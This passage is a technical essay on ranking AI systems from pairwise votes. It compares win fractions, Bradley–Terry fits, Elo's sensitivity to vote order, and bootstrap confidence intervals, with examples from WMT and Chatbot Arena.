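On a balanced set of complete rankings, the three measures therefore agree because of arithmetic, even if the judges are careless, the prompts are badly chosen or the votes are random. *Reliable, Reproducible, and Really Fast Leaderboards with Evalica* (Ustalov, 2024) presents a toolkit that computes average win rates, Bradley–Terry strengths and several other scores from the same votes. If these scores put the systems in the same order, their agreement is not independent evidence for that ranking.

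Their agreement cannot rule out a cycle either. If we reverse one vote that A won against B, one that B won against C and one that C won against A, the record between A and B changes from 11–7 to 10–8, B against C from 8–10 to 7–11, and A against C from 6–2 to 7–1. Each system gains one win and loses another, so the win fractions and fitted strengths stay the same.

Statisticians call the win totals a sufficient statistic because, for a given schedule, they contain all the information in the votes about the strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts Bühlmann and Huber's 1963 proof of the converse. If the probability of each result depends only on the two strengths, and win totals are sufficient, the model must be Bradley–Terry. Their proof uses the same reversal of three votes. Anyone who believes that, for the same schedule and win totals, it matters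 which opponents a system beat needs a different model.

### How an unbalanced schedule separates them

Suppose A beats B by 40 votes to 30, B beats C by 210 to 70, and A is never compared with C. There are no ties.

| System | Wins | Votes | Win fraction | Fitted strength, as π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | 0.571 | 4 |
| B | 240 | 350 | 0.686 | 3 |
| C | 70 | 280 | 0.250 | 1 |

B has the highest win fraction, but A has the highest strength. The two pairs form a chain, so the strengths are easy to fit by hand. A beat B 40 to 30, which gives a strength ratio of 4 to 3, and B beat C 210 to 70, which gives a ratio of 3 to 1. On the Elo scale, A leads B by 50 points, and B leads C by 191. B's win fraction is high because four fifths of its comparisons were against C, the weakest system.

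Average ranks have the same problem as win fractions, because with two systems on each prompt, a system's average rank is 2 minus its win fraction. B's average rank is 1.31 and A's is 1.43.

One fix is to compute a system's win fraction against each opponent separately and average the results, so that a frequent opponent doesn't dominate the score. B then gets (0.429 + 0.750)/2 = 0.589, but A still gets 0.571 because it has no votes against C to include. If every pair has votes, this average gives the same order as a Bradley–Terry fit with equal total weight on each pair, by the proof above.

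The Bradley–Terry fit fills the gap by predicting that A has an 80% chance of beating C. With each system's two opponents counted equally, the expected win fractions are then 0.686 for A, 0.589 for B and 0.225 for C. Evaluators can publish strengths in this form, which is easier to read than log-odds. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does so for 14 language models that wrote plans for images. Its fit leaves out ties, and an algorithm chose the most informative pairs to compare, so raw win fractions would partly reflect which opponents the algorithm chose.

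A's first place is less secure than the strengths suggest. Two equal systems would produce a split of 40–30 or wider more than a quarter of the time. The 80% prediction depends on the logistic curve because nobody compared A with C, so we could not tell from these votes if C beat A. The fit is still the better summary of this record, because ranking B first would mean treating 280 votes against a weak system as evidence about A.

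### The other systems in the pool

Even with a balanced schedule, the ranking depends on which systems are in the pool. In the earlier cycle, adding a second copy of C put B ahead of A. Win fractions and average ranks depend on the pool in the same way.

Machine-learning researchers have argued about this mainly in connection with average ranks. Janez Demšar's 2006 paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* recommended ranking algorithms on each data set and comparing their average ranks with the Friedman test. Ranks are suitable because scores on different data sets may not share a scale, and one extreme result cannot dominate the average. If the Friedman test finds differences among *m* algorithms on *n* data sets, a common follow-up divides the gap between two algorithms' average ranks by √(*m*(*m* + 1)/(6*n*)) to judge whether the two algorithms differ.

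Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, object to the follow-up test because its result for two algorithms depends on which others are included. In their first example, A and B each win on 10 of 20 data sets by the same margin, so a direct comparison shows no difference. They then add three algorithms. B ranks first and A last on the first ten data sets, while A ranks third and B fourth on the other ten. With 1 as the best rank, the average ranks are 4.0 for A and 2.5 for B, and the difference is significant under the test.

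Extra algorithms can also hide a difference. In a simulation with 20 data sets, a sign test, which uses only the two algorithms' wins against each other, detected a real gap 94% of the time. With three far stronger algorithms in the pool, the average-rank test detected it less than 5% of the time. The result also depended on the pool when Benavoli and colleagues compared two classifiers on 54 real data sets, adding each of the ten possible pairs from five other classifiers in turn. The average-rank test found a significant difference between the original two with seven of the added pairs, but not with the other three.

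A developer can produce this effect without intending to. Suppose a new system and its rival each beat the other on half the prompts, and the developer also enters a weaker variant of the new system that always finishes directly behind it. When the rival wins, the order is rival, new system, variant. When the new system wins, the order is new system, variant, rival. The new system's average rank stays at 1.5, while the rival's worsens from 1.5 to 2.0. With four variants, the rival's average rank would be 3.5.

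With one variant, the half-win fractions are 0.75 for the new system and 0.50 for the rival. The Bradley–Terry fit puts the new system 131 Elo points ahead, which implies that it wins 68% of its votes against the rival, but it actually beats the rival only half the time.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two algorithms using only their own results, with the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also accounts for the size of the differences. This is sound advice for comparing two systems, but it does not produce a ranking of many, because the pairwise results may form a cycle and most pairs on a large leaderboard have few votes. A pooled score is useful when someone choosing from a field wants the system that does best against that field, which should then consist of real alternatives, without near-copies.

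### The dispute over ties in machine translation

Machine translation researchers argued over many of these points between 2011 and 2014. The annual Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT) asked judges to rank five systems' translations of a sentence, with ties allowed. The organisers converted each ranking into ten pairwise votes. From 2007 to 2011, a system's official score was the share of its votes that it won or tied, so a tie counted as a full win for both systems.

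*A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) showed how much the treatment of ties mattered in the 2010 English-to-Czech translation contest. When ties counted as wins, CU-BOJAR, a system from Bojar's own university group, scored 65.6%, ahead of the commercial system PC-TRANS with 62.1%. When only outright wins counted, PC-TRANS led by 49.4% to 45.0%. The order changed because CU-BOJAR had tied about a fifth of its votes, and PC-TRANS only about an eighth.

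The paper's explanation was that systems built in similar ways produce similar translations, which judges then mark as ties. This fitted preliminary results from 2011, in which four systems resembling Moses, a widely used translation toolkit, beat a differently built system on the official score but had fewer outright wins. Bojar and colleagues proposed dropping ties, because the official score favoured systems that tied often and counting only wins favoured those that seldom tied.

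The new rule gives the two systems in their example almost equal scores. The published percentages imply that CU-BOJAR won 56.7% of its decisive votes and PC-TRANS 56.6%. The half-win rule, which was not among their candidates, gives about 55.3% and 55.8%. With roughly 1,500 votes per system, neither gap is large enough to show which system is better. The clear leads under the older scores came almost entirely from how those scores treated ties.

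The organisers accepted the argument and dropped ties from the official score in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues, 2012), because the old rule had unfairly rewarded similar systems. They also removed comparisons with human reference translations. Judges nearly always preferred the references, which had lowered the scores of systems that happened to be compared with them often.

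At the same workshop, Lopez (2012), in *Putting Human Assessments of Machine Translation Systems in Order*, advised against the new rule. His main objection was that any pooled fraction depends on the schedule, because it combines votes against different opponents, on different sentences and from different judges. In his example, A always beats B, C and D, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D. B meets A three times and C and D once each, so it wins 2 votes out of 5. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins 2 out of 4 and ranks above B, although B beats it every time.

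Lopez preferred the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. To find it, he took each pair in which the lower-ranked system had won, added up the winning margins, and chose the ranking with the smallest total. Over 25 contests from 2010 and 2011, the total was 396 for the best rankings, 979 for dropping ties, 1,140 for the old official score and 1,215 for counting only wins. The comparison favours his method because that method minimises this total, but it does show that dropping ties did better than the two older scores. He also found cycles in 16 of the 25 contests, so no ranking in those contests could agree with every pair.

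Callison-Burch and colleagues replied with their own example, in which A beats B 100–0 and C 60–40, while B and C tie 50–50. Counting contradictions cannot separate B from C, because neither order contradicts a pairwise result. But C did much better against A, so both win fractions and Bradley–Terry strengths put C second. Lopez's method uses the size of a margin only when a ranking contradicts it, so it ignores C's 40 wins against A.

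To deal with the uneven schedule, the organisers described a score called Expected Wins, which takes a system's win fraction against each opponent and averages these fractions. They had seen the problem when judges could not rank their own team's system. If the makers of a very good system did a lot of judging, rival systems met it less often and rose in the table. Expected Wins and the pooled fraction gave very similar orders in 2012, so the uneven schedule had little effect on that year's ranking.

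In *Efficient Elicitation of Annotations for Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2014) argued that if judges nearly always rate two systems as equal, the final ranking should reflect it. They also cited Hopkins and May (2013), who argued that having to discard data to avoid bias is a sign of a fault in the model. Their alternative was TrueSkill, a rating system built for Xbox Live games. It estimates each system's ability and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it treats a tie as evidence that two abilities are close. A win over a strong opponent raises a rating more than a win over a weak one.

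In tests on the 2013 votes, TrueSkill predicted unseen judgements more accurately than the other models. This may be partly because its algorithm selected its own training pairs, while the other models were trained on random ones. WMT used TrueSkill for the 2014 results, according to the reference site Machine Translate. TrueSkill updates its ratings after every vote, and Sakaguchi and colleagues had to adjust its settings to reduce the effect of vote order.

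## Why Elo ratings depend on the order of the votes

Like TrueSkill, Elo processes the votes one at a time. All systems start with the same rating, and each vote moves points from one of the two compared systems to the other. Processing the same votes in a different order usually changes the final ratings, and sometimes the ranking too.

### The update rule

Suppose systems *i* and *j* have ratings *Rᵢ* and *Rⱼ* just before a vote. The gap between them gives *i*'s expected score *pᵢⱼ* on the logistic curve. Let *s* be *i*'s actual score: 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The update is

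*Rᵢ* ← *Rᵢ* + *K*(*s* − *pᵢⱼ*)

*Rⱼ* ← *Rⱼ* − *K*(*s* − *pᵢⱼ*)

The evaluator chooses the constant *K*, which limits how far one vote can move a rating. At *K* = 32, a win adds 16 points against an equally rated opponent and about 8 against an opponent rated 200 points lower.

The same rule follows from the Bradley–Terry log-likelihood. A single vote's term in it changes at the rate *s* − *pᵢⱼ* as θ*ᵢ* rises, and at the opposite rate as θ*ⱼ* rises. Gradient ascent, a standard way to maximise a function, moves each parameter in proportion to its rate of change:

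θ*ᵢ* ← θ*ᵢ* + η(*s* − *pᵢⱼ*)

θ*ⱼ* ← θ*ⱼ* − η(*s* − *pᵢⱼ*)

Here η is the step size. Multiplying both lines by 173.7 converts the strengths to the Elo scale and gives the Elo update, with *K* = 173.7η, so a *K* of 32 corresponds to a step size of 0.184.

Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, give this derivation and explain how Elo differs from a full fit. A batch fit by gradient ascent adds up the gradient terms for all the votes before each step, and repeats until the total gradient is zero. Elo takes one step per vote, using only that vote's term, and never returns to earlier votes. With a fixed *K*, the ratings also don't settle, because the next win or loss would move them even if they were exactly right.

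The equivalence depends on the logistic curve. Elo's first version used the normal curve, and *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that this version's update was not a gradient step on its own model.

### The same votes in two orders

Two systems, A and B, start at 1000 with *K* = 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. A's expected score in the second vote is then 0.546, so it loses 32 × 0.546 = 17.5 points when B wins. A finishes at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. If B wins first, the final ratings are swapped. The system that won last leads by about 2.9 points, although the record is 1–1 either way and a batch fit gives them equal ratings.

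With more votes the effect can be much larger. In the invented votes, A had 11 wins, 2 ties and 7 losses against B. Running Elo on those 20 votes alone, in two extreme orders, gives these leads for A:

| Order of the votes | A's lead, *K* = 4 | A's lead, *K* = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 wins, 2 ties, 7 losses | 10 | −68 |
| 7 losses, 2 ties, 11 wins | 18 | 179 |
| Batch fit, any order | 70 | 70 |

At *K* = 32, if A's losses come last, A finishes rated below a system it beat 11–7. Lowering *K* to 4 nearly removes the effect of order, but 20 updates of that size are too few to bring the ratings near the batch estimate.

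Later votes count for more because each update shrinks the gap that earlier votes built up. When two systems are close, a new vote between them removes about a fraction *K*/347 of the existing gap before adding its own effect. A vote therefore loses half its influence after about seven more votes on the pair at *K* = 32, and after about 60 at *K* = 4.

Elo ratings therefore depend mainly on recent votes, however many are collected. In the long run, the gap between two systems fluctuates with a standard deviation of about √(173.7*K*) points, which is 26 at *K* = 4 and 75 at *K* = 32, and more votes don't reduce it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) derived a similar figure in *LLMEval* for a judge who picks the better of two models 70% of the time. At *K* = 32, they estimated a variance of 1,514 for one model's rating. That is a standard deviation of 39 points, or 78 for the gap, because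 one model gains the points the other loses.

The recorded votes showed the same effect. Across ten shuffles of 10,000 votes, GPT-4 placed anywhere from first to third. In a longer run, the ranking was still changing between the 100,000th vote and the 100,100th.

### Why a batch fit is order-invariant

All the votes on a pair share the same *pᵢⱼ*, so the log-likelihood depends only on the strengths and the points each system took from each of the others. Reshuffling the votes doesn't change these points, so it doesn't change the log-likelihood either. If Ford's condition holds and the analyst has fixed the arbitrary constant, the log-likelihood has only one maximum, so every order gives the same strengths. This remains true with a ridge penalty, because the penalty depends only on the strengths. Win fractions and average ranks don't depend on the order either, because they are totals divided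 by counts.

The proof applies only to Bradley–Terry strengths that maximize the likelihood of the whole record of votes. A Bradley–Terry model updated after each vote is the Elo system, so its ratings depend on the order of the votes.

Papers use the names "Elo" and "Bradley–Terry" loosely. *PsychePass* (2026), an evaluation of language models as therapists, calls its ratings "Elo" but fits them to all the votes at once. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) uses "Elo" for the sequential update and adds a Bradley–Terry fit because the update is sensitive to the order of the votes. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) suggests the joint name "Bradley–Terry–Élő models" and treats *K* as the learning rate in one method of fitting them. A reader therefore has to check how the ratings were fitted to know whether the order matters.

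### The simulations of 2023

In 2023 many evaluations of language models ran Elo once, in the order the votes came in. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how far such ratings could be trusted. They simulated 1,000 votes without ties between two models that both started at 1400, with win probabilities of 0.51, 0.55, 0.6 and higher for the better one. They then shuffled the same votes, ran Elo again and averaged the ratings over between 1 and 10,000 orders. They also varied *K* from 1 to 64, a range that includes the 16 and 32 common in chess.

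When one model's win probability was 0.6 or more, a single order of the votes was usually enough to separate the two models. Near 0.5, their ratings kept crossing, and a higher *K* made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orders, the minimum the paper recommends, stabilised the ratings.

A second experiment had three models, with A better than B and B better than C. A and C never met. Boubdir and colleagues tried four combinations of win probabilities:

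| A beats B, B beats C | One order, *K* = 1 | 100 orders, *K* = 1 | One order, *K* = 16 | 100 orders, *K* = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 75% | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| 75%, 51% | C above B | C above B | correct | correct |
| 51%, 75% | B above A | B above A | B above A | correct |
| 54%, 51% | correct | correct | C above B | correct |

The paper marks only the two errors that survived 100 reshuffles, but four of the single-order rankings are wrong as well.

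Vote order has little to do with the two errors in the second column of results. In the 51%–75% case, B gains points by beating C, and A can rise only by taking points from B afterwards. At *K* = 1, the votes ran out before A caught up, leaving average ratings of 1434 for A and 1454 for B. At *K* = 16, A led by 7 points, which is what a 51% chance of winning implies.

Reshuffling the votes also can't correct for an unlucky sample. If the better model wins each vote with probability 0.51, the worse one still wins a majority of 1,000 votes about a quarter of the time. A batch fit would then rank the worse model first too.

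The researchers repeated the tests on human votes for 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-T5-XXL, a Google model, won 64% of its votes against a smaller version and stayed ahead at every setting. Two versions of another model, Dolly, split their votes 51–49. Their ranking was unstable in a single run but became stable with 100 orders of the votes and a fairly small *K*.

*(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) still follows this advice by running Elo on many permutations of its votes.

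### What averaging over orders leaves behind

Averaging removes most of the noise from order, but the result still depends on *K*, and it can be too small or too large.

The average Elo lead is too small when there are too few votes for the ratings to settle, as in the simulation at *K* = 1. For the 20 invented votes between A and B, the average lead over all possible orders is roughly 14 points at *K* = 4 and 60 at *K* = 32, compared with a batch estimate of 70.

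With many votes, the average rating gap between two systems is instead larger than the true gap. In the long run, the average expected score equals the true one. But the logistic curve flattens as the lead grows, so a rise in the gap changes the expected score less than a fall of the same size, and the average gap has to exceed the true gap to compensate. With two systems and a true expected score of *p*, the excess is about *K*(*p* − ½) points. For a system that wins 90% of its votes, this comes to 13 points at *K* = 32 and less than 2 at *K* = 4.

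Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, study the general case, with any number of players and a cap on the ratings. They show that long-run Elo ratings are biased in general, and they prove upper bounds on the squared bias and the variance, with both bounds proportional to the step size. Their main result is that if the step size is small enough for the number of games, ratings averaged over time come close to the true strengths, at a rate that nearly matches the best batch methods. An evaluator can therefore get good estimates from averaged Elo ratings, but only with a well-chosen *K*, which a batch fit doesn't need.

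Elo ratings averaged over many vote orders can still rank models differently from a batch fit. *am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) averaged Elo ratings over 1,000 shuffles of 4,321 early Arena votes on 20 models. The averaged ratings put Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while a batch fit reversed their order. The head-to-head votes showed no clear winner, and the two models had equally many wins over stronger models, but Vicuna had lost less often to both stronger and weaker ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that Elo gave too much weight to Koala's many wins over weak models. The two methods predicted votes about equally well, with mean squared errors of 0.1238 for averaged Elo and 0.1234 for the batch fit.

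### Chatbot Arena's switch

When Chatbot Arena opened, LMSYS saw that the site's Elo ratings varied considerably. The team looked for a value of *K* that would keep the ratings stable but still let a strong new model climb quickly. It settled on shuffling all the votes 1,000 times and combining the resulting ratings. This gave consistent scores, but the team also used the same 1,000 runs to compute its confidence intervals, and in December 2023 it reported that the intervals had been too wide.

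The published score combined 1,000 runs, while the interval showed how much a single run could vary. LMSYS describes the old intervals as effectively those of the original online Elo estimates. Once there are many votes, the spread of single runs depends mainly on *K*. At *K* = 4, the rating gap between two systems has a standard deviation of about 26 points across runs. By contrast, the sampling error of a batch fit keeps shrinking as votes are added. For two equal systems with *n* votes between them, it is about 347/√*n*, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 3.5 after 10,000.

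Intervals from reshuffling can also be far too narrow, because reshuffling doesn't measure how much the ratings would change with different votes. If two systems split 20 votes 10–10, changing the order at *K* = 1 moves the final gap by well under a point, but the sampling error of the batch estimate is 78 points.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to redraw the votes with replacement 1,000 times and run Elo on each redraw. The resulting interval includes sampling error, but it also still includes noise from the order of the votes.

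LMSYS instead replaced Elo with the batch fit and resampled the votes to get intervals, a method the next section examines. The average ratings barely changed, and the ranking was almost the same. The intervals changed more: they became narrower for models with many votes, and new models with few votes now had visibly wider ones.

### Four methods on two sets of votes

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared Elo and the Bradley–Terry batch fit with two other methods, Glicko and a Markov-chain method. Glicko is sequential, like Elo, but it also keeps a "rating deviation" for each system, which shrinks as votes accumulate and makes later updates smaller. In the Markov-chain method, imaginary walkers move between systems. At each step, a walker picks one of its current system's votes at random and goes to the winner with probability 0.8, or otherwise to the loser.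 Systems where the walkers spend more time rank higher. This method uses only the counts, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the ranking.

One data set had 244,978 Arena votes on 57 models, with 954 to 30,416 votes per model. The other, SLAM, had 2,858 votes on 11 models and a nearly balanced schedule. For triples in which one model had beaten a second and the second had beaten a third, the researchers counted how often the ranking kept that order. They also fitted each method to three quarters of the votes and scored its predictions for the rest, with 1 being perfect.

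| Method | Triples kept, Arena | Triples kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77% | 57% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68% | 53% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 57% | 53% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51% | 52% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The batch fit kept the most triples on both sets, while Elo predicted the Arena votes best. Daynauth and colleagues say the batch fit predicted the Arena votes less well because Bradley–Terry overrates models with very lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the equations of the fit, which make each model's expected points equal its actual points on the training votes. A random quarter of the votes should have nearly the same mix of opponents and results. The prediction score compares expected and actual wins, so the gap could arise if the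 fit and the test treat ties differently. The Arena result is weak evidence that Elo predicts better.

One argument against Elo is that its rankings are unstable. On the SLAM votes, Elo gave different rankings at *K* = 3 and *K* = 5. At *K* = 25, two separate averages over 10,000 vote orders still disagreed about which of two models was better. Averaging over that many orders leaves an error of about one point, so the two models must have had almost the same rating. With about 520 votes per model, the sampling error is at least 15 points, so no method could have ranked them reliably. The disagreement makes the table harder to reproduce, but it is little evidence of any difference between the models.

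Daynauth and colleagues advise against Elo for ranking language models. They recommend Bradley–Terry for small controlled evaluations and Glicko for large uneven ones, where a new model might otherwise rank too high on a few votes. Estimating ratings from all the votes at once, with an interval around each, would also show how uncertain such a model's rating is, without making the ranking depend on the order of the votes.

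### When sequential ratings make sense

Elo gives recent games more weight than old ones, and *K* controls how much more. This suits chess, where recent games are a better guide to a player's current strength. The US Chess Federation lowers *K* as a player completes more games, so newcomers' ratings change quickly and established players' ratings stay steady. An update also takes very little arithmetic and uses only two ratings and one result, so organisers around the world can do it without a central record.

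Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, also give a theoretical argument. They compare Elo's prediction errors with those of the best fixed strengths chosen after seeing all the results, which is what a batch fit finds. Elo's average extra error per game is at most a constant times √(*N*/*T*) for *N* players and *T* games. This bound holds even if the players' strengths change or the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. The proof uses a step size that shrinks over time, but many Elo systems keep *K* fixed.

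Tang and colleagues also tested how well sequential methods predicted the next result on eight data sets, including 1.49 million Arena votes on 129 models. On the Arena votes, Elo's average loss was 0.6607, compared with 0.6602 for Glicko and 0.6619 for a method that tracks every pair separately. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693. Elo did about as well as the more complex sequential methods, but they did not include a batch fit in this comparison.

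Most of these advantages don't carry over to a leaderboard of fixed models. The operator has every vote in one place, and a new vote adds to only one entry in the table of counts. Refitting takes more computation than an Elo update, but the amount depends on the number of pairs of models, not the number of votes.

Hosted models are a harder case because a company can change one without telling anyone. LMSYS acknowledges this and tries to use dated versions where companies offer them. Until it adopted the batch fit, it pooled the votes for the two versions of GPT-4 that turned out to be 49 points apart. When a batch fit pools such versions, it estimates a mixture of their strengths, weighted by the number of votes involving each version.

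A sequential rating would eventually reflect the change, but the change might not be noticeable. Against a stable field of similar strength, one model's rating fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 53 points at *K* = 32, enough to hide a 49-point drop. At *K* = 4 the standard deviation is about 19 points, but the rating takes about 120 votes to fall halfway to its new level. Arena's shuffled Elo could not have tracked the change at all, because shuffling discards the order in which the votes were cast.

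An evaluator who knows when a model changed can enter the two versions as separate systems. Without a date, the evaluator can fit each month's votes separately and check whether the model's lead over stable rivals has changed by more than sampling error. Some batch methods, such as Rémi Coulom's whole-history rating of 2008, also allow strengths to change over time, though Tang and colleagues note that whole-history rating takes more computation than Elo. None of these methods alone can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the voters, which is why LMSYS put the old GPT-4 back online.

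## Bootstrap intervals for strengths, and what they cover

After dropping Elo, LMSYS estimated the uncertainty of its scores with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new sets of votes from the recorded ones and repeats the batch fit on each set. The variation in strengths across these fits approximates how much they would vary if the whole evaluation were run hundreds of times with fresh votes, which would be too expensive.

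### Redraw, refit, repeat

For strengths, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the resampling unit, for example prompts.
2. Draw as many units as the data contain, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Count the votes in the drawn units and refit the strengths.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, recording the strengths each time.
5. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded values.

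Each redraw of the invented votes has 20 prompts and leaves out, on average, about seven of the original ones. Suppose the eight orders in the earlier table appear 8, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1 times. A then beats B by 10–8 with two ties, and B beats C by 9–8 with three ties. After refitting, A is only 41 Elo points above B, down from 82, and B is now ahead of C. Repeating this thousands of times shows how far chance could have moved each lead.

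The redraws show how precise an estimate is but don't improve it. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) explains that they centre on the estimate from the actual data, not on the true value, and their average would have twice the bias of the original estimate. Arena's earlier code nevertheless used the median of 100 redraws as each model's published rating, according to Clayton's *How I Sped Up the ChatBot Arena Ratings Calculations*. With so many votes this did little harm, but a single fit to all the votes would have avoided the extra noise.

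### Percentile and pivot intervals

Step 5 gives a percentile interval, which is simply the range of the middle 95% of the redraws. A pivot interval uses the same redraws differently. It assumes that the redrawn strengths scatter around the estimate in the same way as the estimate scatters around the true value. If the 97.5th percentile is 100 points above the estimate, then the estimate could itself be 100 points above the truth, so the interval extends 100 points below the estimate. With an estimate θ̂ and percentiles *q*₂.₅ and *q*₉₇.₅, the two intervals are

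percentile: from *q*₂.₅ to *q*₉₇.₅

pivot: from 2θ̂ − *q*₉₇.₅ to 2θ̂ − *q*₂.₅

The percentile and pivot intervals are the same if the redraws scatter symmetrically. They differ for lopsided records with few votes because, on the logistic curve, each extra win adds more Elo points when the lead is already large. Suppose one system beats another 45–5, a lead of 382 Elo points. The lower and upper percentiles of the redraws are 41 and 49 wins, which give a percentile interval of 263 to 676 points. The pivot interval is 87 to 500. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution gives 222 to 585, so the percentile interval is too high and the pivot interval is too low.

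The pivot interval also depends on the scale used to compute it. Computed on the win probability, it runs from 0.82 to 0.98, which converts to 263 to 676 Elo points, instead of the 87 to 500 computed directly in Elo points. Percentile intervals don't have this problem, as Hesterberg points out, because converting every redraw to another scale leaves their order unchanged.

With even fewer votes, some redraws have no finite estimate. If the record is 18–2, about 12% of the redraws contain no loss, so the upper end of the percentile interval is infinite unless the fit includes a penalty.

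### Simulating votes from the fitted model

A parametric bootstrap keeps the schedule and simulates each vote from the fitted probabilities instead of redrawing the data. It is useful for unbeaten systems, where redrawing fails. A 20–0 record with a ridge penalty of λ = 1 gave a lead of about 460 points. Every redraw of that record is also 20–0, so the redrawn interval has zero width. The fitted model gives the winner a 93% chance per vote, so most simulated records include a loss or two, and the parametric interval has some width.

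The simulation is only as accurate as the fitted model, which treats the votes as independent and assumes that the logistic curve is right. A model fitted with the half-win rule also has no probability for a tie, so it can simulate only wins and losses. For very small samples, though, Hesterberg suggests that making extra assumptions like these may be better than redrawing the data.

### Why 100 redraws are too few

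With 100 redraws, only two or three lie beyond each end of a 95% interval, so each endpoint depends on a few extreme values. If the redraws are roughly normally distributed, the random error in each endpoint is about 27% of the standard error with 100 redraws, 8% with 1,000 and 3% with 10,000. For a score with a 95% interval of ±10 points, the error with 100 redraws is about 1.4 points.

Hesterberg calculates that about 15,000 redraws are needed for a 95% probability that the tail beyond an endpoint is between 2.25% and 2.75%. He recommends 10,000 for routine use. By the same calculation, with 100 redraws the tail could easily be anything from almost nothing to 5.6%.

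Using too few redraws doesn't necessarily lower the coverage, because some intervals are too long and others too short. But two people who analyse the same votes can get noticeably different intervals. If only 100 redraws are possible, a steadier interval extends 1.96 times the standard deviation of the redrawn strengths on each side of the estimate. Its width is typically off by about 7%.

Computing time is rarely a good reason to stop at 100 bootstrap refits. Clayton cut the time for 100 refits of about 1.7 million Arena votes from 19 minutes to 8 seconds. The largest speedups came from grouping identical results and drawing the number of times each one appears, instead of drawing votes one by one. At that speed, 10,000 refits would take about 13 minutes.

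### Choosing what to redraw

Clayton's first attempt at this was fast but gave very different results. It resampled the rows of the grouped table, so each draw included or left out all the identical votes on a pair together, even though those votes came from many separate conversations.

The opposite mistake is more common. If several votes share a prompt, a particularly easy or odd prompt can affect all of them, and redrawing them separately makes the data look more informative than they are. Suppose that each prompt has *m* votes on a system, each with variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is

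*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)ρσ² = *m*σ² [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Correlation between votes on the same prompt multiplies the variance for independent votes by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation. With 2,000 votes on 100 prompts, *m* is 20, and if ρ is 0.1 the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error is then √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times as large, so an interval of ±20 points that assumes independent votes should be ±34. The 2,000 votes give about as much precision as 690 independent ones.

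Redrawing whole prompts accounts for the correlation without requiring an estimate of ρ. The same method works for tasks with several prompts each, and for judges who cast many votes. The choice also determines which hypothetical repetition of the evaluation the interval describes:

| Unit redrawn | Votes that stay together | What the interval allows for |
|---|---|---|
| Single votes | none | new votes, each with its own prompt and judge |
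| Prompts | all votes on a prompt | new prompts of the same kind, with the same judges |
| Tasks | all votes on a task's prompts | new tasks of the same kind |
| Judges | all votes by a judge | new judges from the same pool, on the same prompts |

To allow for both new prompts and new judges, one can resample prompts and judges independently, then weight each vote by the number of times its prompt was drawn multiplied by the number of times its judge was drawn.

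*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured how the choice of resampling unit affects the width of the intervals. Four language models wrote research proposals for 200 sets of scientific papers, and an AI judge compared every pair of proposals within each set, giving 1,200 comparisons. Redrawing whole sets instead of individual comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The largest change was from 43 to 54 Elo points, equivalent to losing more than a third of that model's votes. The ranking was the same in all 10,000 redraws with either unit, because the gaps between the models were large.

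The effect can be much greater. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for evaluation statistics, cites Miller's 2024 finding that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same question. If the standard error triples, the data provide only as much information as a ninth as many independent answers.

On Arena, almost every vote has its own prompt, but many visitors vote more than once. In January 2024 the average was about 2.7 votes per user. If votes by the same user had a correlation of 0.05 and every user cast the average number, the standard errors would be about 4% too small. Heavy users make the problem worse, because *m* is large for them.

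Evaluators can only redraw units that they have recorded. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) redrew single votes because its stored results no longer showed which comparisons belonged to the same prompt. *GraphForge* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, redrew the results separately for each pair of systems in its main ranking. For a smaller comparison, it redrew whole tasks and kept the results of all three pairs on a task together, which is safer when the pairs share tasks.

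Bootstrap intervals are poor when there are few units to resample. Three judges can be drawn in only ten different combinations. The standard error also tends to be too small by a factor of √((*n* − 1)/*n*) for *n* units, or about 18% for three judges. Hesterberg encountered a severe case in a British survey of welfare fraud that had sampled two people from each group. Resampling within the groups made the standard error too small by a factor of √½. The same would happen if an evaluator had only two votes per pair of systems and resampled each pair's votes separately.

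### What ties do to standard errors

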